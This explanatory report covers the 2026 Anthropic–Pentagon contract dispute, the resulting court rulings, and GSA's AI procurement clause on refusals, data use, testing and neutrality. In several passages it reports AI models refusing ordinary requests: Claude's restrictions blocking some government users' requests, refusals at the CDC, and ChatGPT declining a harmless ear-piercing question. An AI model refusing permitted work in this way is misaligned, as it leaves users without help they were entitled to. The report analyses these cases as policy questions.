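Someone can share Anthropic's concerns and still think it shouldn't have the final word. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei, but he objected to a vendor holding "veto power" over the department. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic.

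Commanders also need to know beforehand whether a tool will work. Michael said Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. A commander relying on ten suppliers, each with its own forbidden uses, would have trouble knowing which tools would work.

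This is a good argument for buying a different model, but a much weaker one for telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the operation, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. Tillipman adds that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time.

Others defend contractual limits as a stopgap while Congress does nothing. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, find it worrying that Anthropic's resolve, rather than any law, stopped the department from using Claude in autonomous weapons. They want Congress to bar contractors from supplying AI for such weapons or for mass surveillance, or to make the department certify that it isn't using AI in these ways. As a precedent they cite Section 889 of the 2019 defence act,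 which restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies and which agencies then turned into procurement rules. Until Congress passes a similar law, a vendor's refusal may be the only obstacle to these uses.

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Harvard law student Gantt (2026) argues against relying on vendors. He agrees with both red lines but thinks Anthropic has no democratic authority to draw them. A new chief executive could quietly drop them, and Gantt expected shareholders to dislike costly principles once the company went public. He also doubts that Anthropic could detect a breach on some classified systems, or that a court would order a president to stop using AI in a military operation.

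Gantt also argues that private limits reduce the pressure for public ones. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, few people would have noticed, and Congress would have had less reason to act. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when the Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI and Congress responded by passing FISA.

Gantt is right about authority, but his argument about pressure is more speculative. He concedes that the dispute became a public spectacle, and it did so because Anthropic refused to give way. A company can also keep its position while asking for a law. Tillipman, who approaches the question through procurement, reaches much the same conclusion.

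### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had excluded it under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers federal information technology more broadly, and challenges to exclusions under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the § 4713 exclusion. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

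In her full decision on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. She also held the designation unlawful under § 3252. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she thought Michael's friendly email of 4 March was hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat. Lin left the department free to choose another vendor.

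On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for finding a security risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Katsas rejected the free speech claim because he thought the department had acted because of Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its opinions.

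The statutes' wording may explain part of the split. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while Section 4713 refers to "any person". But the judges also read the facts differently. Lin looked at one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that staff had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

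As a result, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The D.C. Circuit's decision did not concern Trump's government-wide order or Hegseth's wider ban, both of which Lin had ruled against. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

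### What a refusal now costs

A vendor that rejects the government's terms has always risked losing the contract, but it now also risks losing its other defence work and perhaps some private customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

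The government later described the § 3252 designation much more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. But by then many customers had read Hegseth's post.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes. But silence may not protect them, because the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the department acted on the refusal itself. A company that refused in private could therefore be excluded too. Tillipman worries that frightened companies won't push back even when the terms are bad for both sides.

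A vendor with a model the government badly wants still has some leverage. OpenAI says it kept control of its safety stack, and in April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. A small company with an ordinary product lacks that leverage. Even OpenAI's position looks less secure since September, when the D.C. Circuit counted restrictions built into a model as evidence of a security risk, because a safety stack contains many such restrictions.

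## What should a federal AI contract require, and what does GSA's clause now say?

While the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing two contract terms, GSA was writing standard terms for civilian agencies. On 6 March 2026, three days after Hegseth signed his finding against the company, GSA published a draft clause that would have let agencies use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The Pentagon had kept most of its own terms private, and Tillipman told FedScoop that the draft gave outsiders their first look at "a real crack at an AI regulation".

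GSA intended the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for its Multiple Award Schedule catalogue. It delayed the rollout and took comments until 3 April, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). It published a heavily revised draft on 17 June and received more than 75 further comments by August. GSA published the final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

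The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was by far the broadest of the three. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the final version in detail.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Large language models (LLMs) that process government data, with exceptions for incidental use and common commercial products | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data; not a contractor's internal tools |
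| Refusals and lawful use | No refusals based on the vendor's own policies; licence for any lawful government purpose | GSA drops the lawful-use terms | No reported return |
| Data and ownership | Government owns its data, custom work and feedback; no training of commercial models | Same training ban; vendor keeps its existing intellectual property | More protection for the vendor's independent work; a definition of government usage context |
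| Testing | Government tests with undisclosed methods; suspension until the vendor fixes problems | Same suspension rule; notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause | Government tests; suspension at any time |
| Foreign components | Complete ban | Screening based on risk | Foreign-control rules, with exceptions for some open models |
| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Principles remain | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |

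The "any lawful use" language seems to have lasted three months. In Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026), Tillipman said GSA had removed it in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes a retreat from the sweeping licence. The ban on refusals was part of that licence, so GSA probably removed it at the same time, and Will's account of the final changes doesn't mention its return.

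The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service. But a usage policy conflicts only if it takes away a right that the clause gives the government. With no lawful-use licence in the clause, a vendor selling to civilian agencies can probably keep most of its usage policy.

### Governing a purchase and controlling a product

In her essay on the March draft, Tillipman distinguishes between governance and control. Governance means a buyer can see what a system does, test it, limit what the vendor does with the data and leave when it wants to. Control begins when the buyer dictates how the vendor builds and runs its product. She thought GSA was right to want governance, but that its draft went well into control.

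The draft's portability rules required vendors to let agencies export their data, including conversation histories and custom knowledge bases, in open formats complete enough to rebuild everything in another system. Tillipman supports this requirement without reservation. But the draft also prohibited proprietary technologies that "create vendor dependencies". That would have regulated how vendors design their products, and a vendor could reasonably worry that any distinctive feature would make its product harder to leave and so count as a dependency.

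Tillipman thinks the government obviously should test what it buys, but GSA reserved the right to use its own benchmarks without disclosing the data or methods, and to suspend a system over the results. As with the classified test of frontier models, she accepts some secrecy but wants defined criteria and a process for fixing failures. She also had trouble seeing how a vendor could comply with the rule to use "only American AI Systems". It was unclear, for example, whether a model counted as American if a US company had trained it on data processed overseas.

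The ban on refusals also conflicted with another part of the draft. A system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that vendors didn't have to retrain their models, so the ban was apparently aimed at the safety systems around the model. But models also learn to refuse during training, and it can be hard to tell where a given refusal came from. Tillipman once asked ChatGPT whether a needle or a device was better for piercing a child's ears, and it wouldn't answer. She thinks the combination of needles and children probably triggered a guardrail.

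Vendors often block medical or legal questions because the model may give a confident wrong answer. Suppose a benefits agency asks a model whether an applicant's records show a disabling condition, and the vendor blocks such questions. Under the March draft, keeping the block might have breached the ban on refusals, but removing it would have made the system less truthful, and GSA also required truthfulness. The vendor had to make only "commercial efforts" towards truthfulness, while the ban on refusals was unqualified, so the vendor's lawyers might well have told it to remove the block. Tillipman points out that GSA hadn't settled who would pay if the agency then relied on a wrong answer.

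Other refusals mainly protect the vendor's reputation, and removing them wouldn't make the answers less accurate. The draft treated both kinds alike. An agency and a vendor could agree to change the ban for an order, but Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard terms.

### What a vendor learns from its customer

Tillipman thinks the most valuable part of the clause is its attempt to address informational advantage, her term for what a vendor learns about the government from how it uses a system, beyond the content it submits. She distinguishes this from the ordinary data that any online service produces.

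Telemetry is the data a vendor needs to keep the service running, such as response times, crashes and computing load, and a sensible buyer would let the vendor collect it. "Data dust" is the record of how users behave, such as what they ask about, which answers they reject and which features they return to. Thousands of rejected answers together may show what an agency is working on, where it struggles and what it is likely to buy next. A vendor could use that information to set its prices or write its next bid.

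The March draft gave the government ownership of all feedback. Some feedback is harmless, such as a user's report of an invented citation, which helps every customer. But a long series of corrections from one office may reveal that office's priorities.

This is why Tillipman thinks the promise "we don't train on your data" protects customers much less than they assume. It covers only training on prompts and outputs, so a vendor can keep it and still store usage records, analyse them and share the results with its sales team. GSA's drafts went further. They included logs and metadata in "government data" and barred vendors from using that data to improve their models or inform their business strategy.

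GSA also wanted to own much of this information. Its March draft would have automatically given the government any rights a vendor acquired in improvements or feedback connected with government data. Tillipman thinks government ownership is reasonable for a workflow that a vendor builds specially for an agency, but less so for what a vendor learns while running a shared commercial model. For example, if the vendor's engineers notice that federal users ignore long answers, they have nothing to hand over to the government.

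Tillipman prefers to restrict what the vendor may do with the information, and to back the restrictions with audits and exit rights. She concedes that government ownership has one advantage, since the vendor must then ask permission, whereas under a use restriction the government has to prove misuse. She also concedes that most agencies lack the staff to enforce use restrictions. Her approach fits the technology better than ownership does, but it will do little for an agency that never audits its vendors.

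### When does a log reveal the government's work?

The June draft restricted the use of logs but exempted "technical system-level data", such as token counts and processing times, if it contained no "government usage context", a phrase GSA didn't define. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, called this a serious gap because exempt records would lose many of the clause's protections. The vendor would also be the first to decide which records were exempt, inside its own systems, with no duty to record what it had excluded or why. It might have reused or deleted the data before anyone asked.

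She proposed asking three questions about a record:

1. Did the government's use of the system under this contract produce it in this form?
2. Does it show how the government works, rather than just how well the system ran?
3. If no single record does so, do the records together reasonably support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods?

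Suppose lawyers at a health agency use a chatbot to draft enforcement notices. In three weeks they start 300 notices about one type of medical device and abandon 180 when prompted for test results. The vendor logs the time of each session, the template used and where the user stopped.

The answer to the first question is yes, because the log exists only through the agency's use. The second is harder to answer from a single session, because the lawyer may have taken a break, or the system may have been slow, in which case the record is mostly about performance. But all 300 sessions together suggest that the agency is preparing to act against the makers of this device and lacks the evidence it needs. Neither is public, and the manufacturers would want to know both. The records therefore pass the third question and deserve protection, even though each looks like ordinary telemetry.

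If the vendor kept only an average across all its customers, such as the share of drafts that users abandon, the figure probably wouldn't support any such inference. The level of aggregation matters because records that show nothing about the government as a whole may still reveal a lot about a single agency. Tillipman noted that GSA still had to choose a level. It also had to decide how significant an inference must be to count as material.

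GSA largely adopted her test. The final clause defines government usage context as any record or group of records that results from the government's use of the LLM under the contract. The record or group of records must also reveal how the government works or reasonably support "a material inference" about the same four things Tillipman listed. She had put her questions to GSA at its July listening session, according to FedScoop. When Will (2026) asked her about the result in *‘Hallelujah’*, she was "obviously thrilled".

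The definition settles neither of the choices she raised. It doesn't specify whether "the Government" means the ordering agency or the whole government, and a vendor and a contracting officer can still interpret "material" differently. In practice, the vendor still classifies its own records, but a contracting officer who objects can now cite a standard.

### Can a vendor reuse the lesson?

A definition of protected records doesn't determine what a vendor may do with what it learns from them. Tillipman gives the example of a vendor whose contract requires it to study where government users abandon a workflow and to improve that workflow. The vendor may not use the abandonment data to improve its commercial model. Suppose it finds that people finish more often when the software asks for missing documents at the start, and other customers' experience supports this. The definition doesn't settle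 whether the vendor would still be using government data if it later redesigned a bank's software on that principle.

In August, Tillipman asked GSA to specify

- when applying a general lesson remains a prohibited use of government data;
- which access controls or other safeguards are enough to show compliance;
- when a later use needs written authorisation;
- what a vendor must show to prove that it developed something independently.

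She suggested borrowing from the FAR's rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which deal with contractors that gain inside information through their work. If the same engineers handle government data and develop the commercial product, the government could infer misuse. The vendor could rebut that inference with dated product plans or proof that it had kept the teams apart. GSA would have to extend the rules, because they concern advantages in later federal competitions, and a vendor can profit from what it learns without bidding again.

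GSA doesn't appear to have fully met any of the four requests. It came closest on independent development. The final clause broadens the definition of "Background Data", the vendor's own material, to include intellectual property the vendor developed independently of the contract. That protects independent work but doesn't establish how to prove that the work was independent. Tillipman told Will that "a lot of work" remained in this area.

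### Cost, open models and Palantir

Vendors complain about cost partly because they would have to treat the government differently from their other customers. Tillipman accepts that special federal restrictions may require separate systems, new controls and new promises from suppliers, and that large companies can absorb this more easily than small ones. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed many of the June changes but asked for a phased timetable. GSA allowed three weeks between publishing the final clause and making it mandatory for new contracts. It did cap the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, which is $500,000 on a $2 million order.

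The June draft required contractors to flow down its terms to the companies that developed, operated or integrated an LLM. But the publisher of an open model may never see government data or know that the government uses the model. Nvidia argued that such publishers couldn't comply and that the rule would therefore exclude their models, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

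GSA mostly accepted this. It now counts a company as a subcontractor only if the company handles government data in connection with the contract. That probably excludes the publisher of a downloaded model but includes a developer whose API receives government documents. A small firm that builds on such an API therefore still has what Tillipman called a "David and Goliath problem" with its supplier.

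GSA was less generous with its foreign-control requirements. Contractors don't have to pass them down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose publishers release the code and training data as well as the model. The exception doesn't cover models whose publishers release only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had defended those models in a joint letter in July.

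Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA had no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule, that the obligations were incompatible with customary commercial practice, and that it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for other companies' models. Palantir can't guarantee how another company's model will behave, but it does choose which models to offer and can control where the data goes.

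GSA kept the main contractor responsible but asks it to use "best efforts" to vet and oversee subcontractors, which is a demanding standard but not a guarantee. The contractor must also report a material violation within 72 hours. This should lower the contractor's False Claims Act risk when a supplier breaches the terms without its knowledge.

### Testing for "ideological content"

The March draft required AI systems to be neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". GSA took this requirement from Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI", but extended it from language models to AI systems generally. Tillipman thinks agencies can legitimately demand that AI systems be accurate and that vendors not deliberately build bias into them. But she objected that the government would judge neutrality by secret methods, under a policy whose own title was not neutral.

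The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other civil liberties groups also objected to the principles over the summer. GSA then removed most of the language. Vendors must now make reasonable efforts to make their models prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users want factual information, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah", though she noted that GSA was limited in what it could change while the president's order remained in force. An agency can still add a stricter clause, as the Energy Department did in May.

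GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. She fears that officials could apply it to whatever they dislike. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thought the final wording still left some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts had.

One change instead gave GSA more power to suspend a model. The June version let GSA suspend a model until the vendor had fixed its performance, while the final clause allows suspension "at any time". GSA may need to turn off a model quickly, such as when there is a security problem. But an official who dislikes a model's answers on climate change, for example, may no longer need to show that it performed badly. A vendor that depends on federal sales might change the answers without being asked.

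### Is a strict default better than a negotiated one?

Tillipman acknowledges a reasonable defence of the March draft. Most agencies don't have the technical or legal staff to negotiate good AI terms, so a strict standard clause may be the only protection they get. She replies that the government should build that capacity, and that one overloaded clause can't substitute for it. She would have kept the rules on data use, testing, disclosure, portability, supply chains, incidents and model changes, and removed the parts that conflict with them.

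Building capacity takes years, though, and Tillipman has described a shrinking acquisition workforce. In the meantime, the defence is fairly strong for limits on data, because a ban on commercial training binds the vendor even if the agency never thought to ask for one. It is much weaker for refusals, because an agency without experts is the least able to judge which safeguards it can do without, and the March draft would have removed them by default. The final clause is closer to the version she wanted, with strict rules on data and lighter ones on the product.

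GSA can still change the clause fairly easily. It is a class deviation, meaning GSA departed from its own acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts before formal rulemaking. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation, which would involve another round of public comment. Contracting officers must use it in new contracts where it applies and may add it to existing ones.

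GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in an update on 6 November, but it is unclear whether it kept to that date. It had announced no dates for the formal rulemaking by early October, and on 27 November Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, described the rulemaking as still to come. Zava recommends that private companies meanwhile copy the part of the clause that gives the customer notice when a vendor replaces a model, access to the new model and the right to run its own tests.
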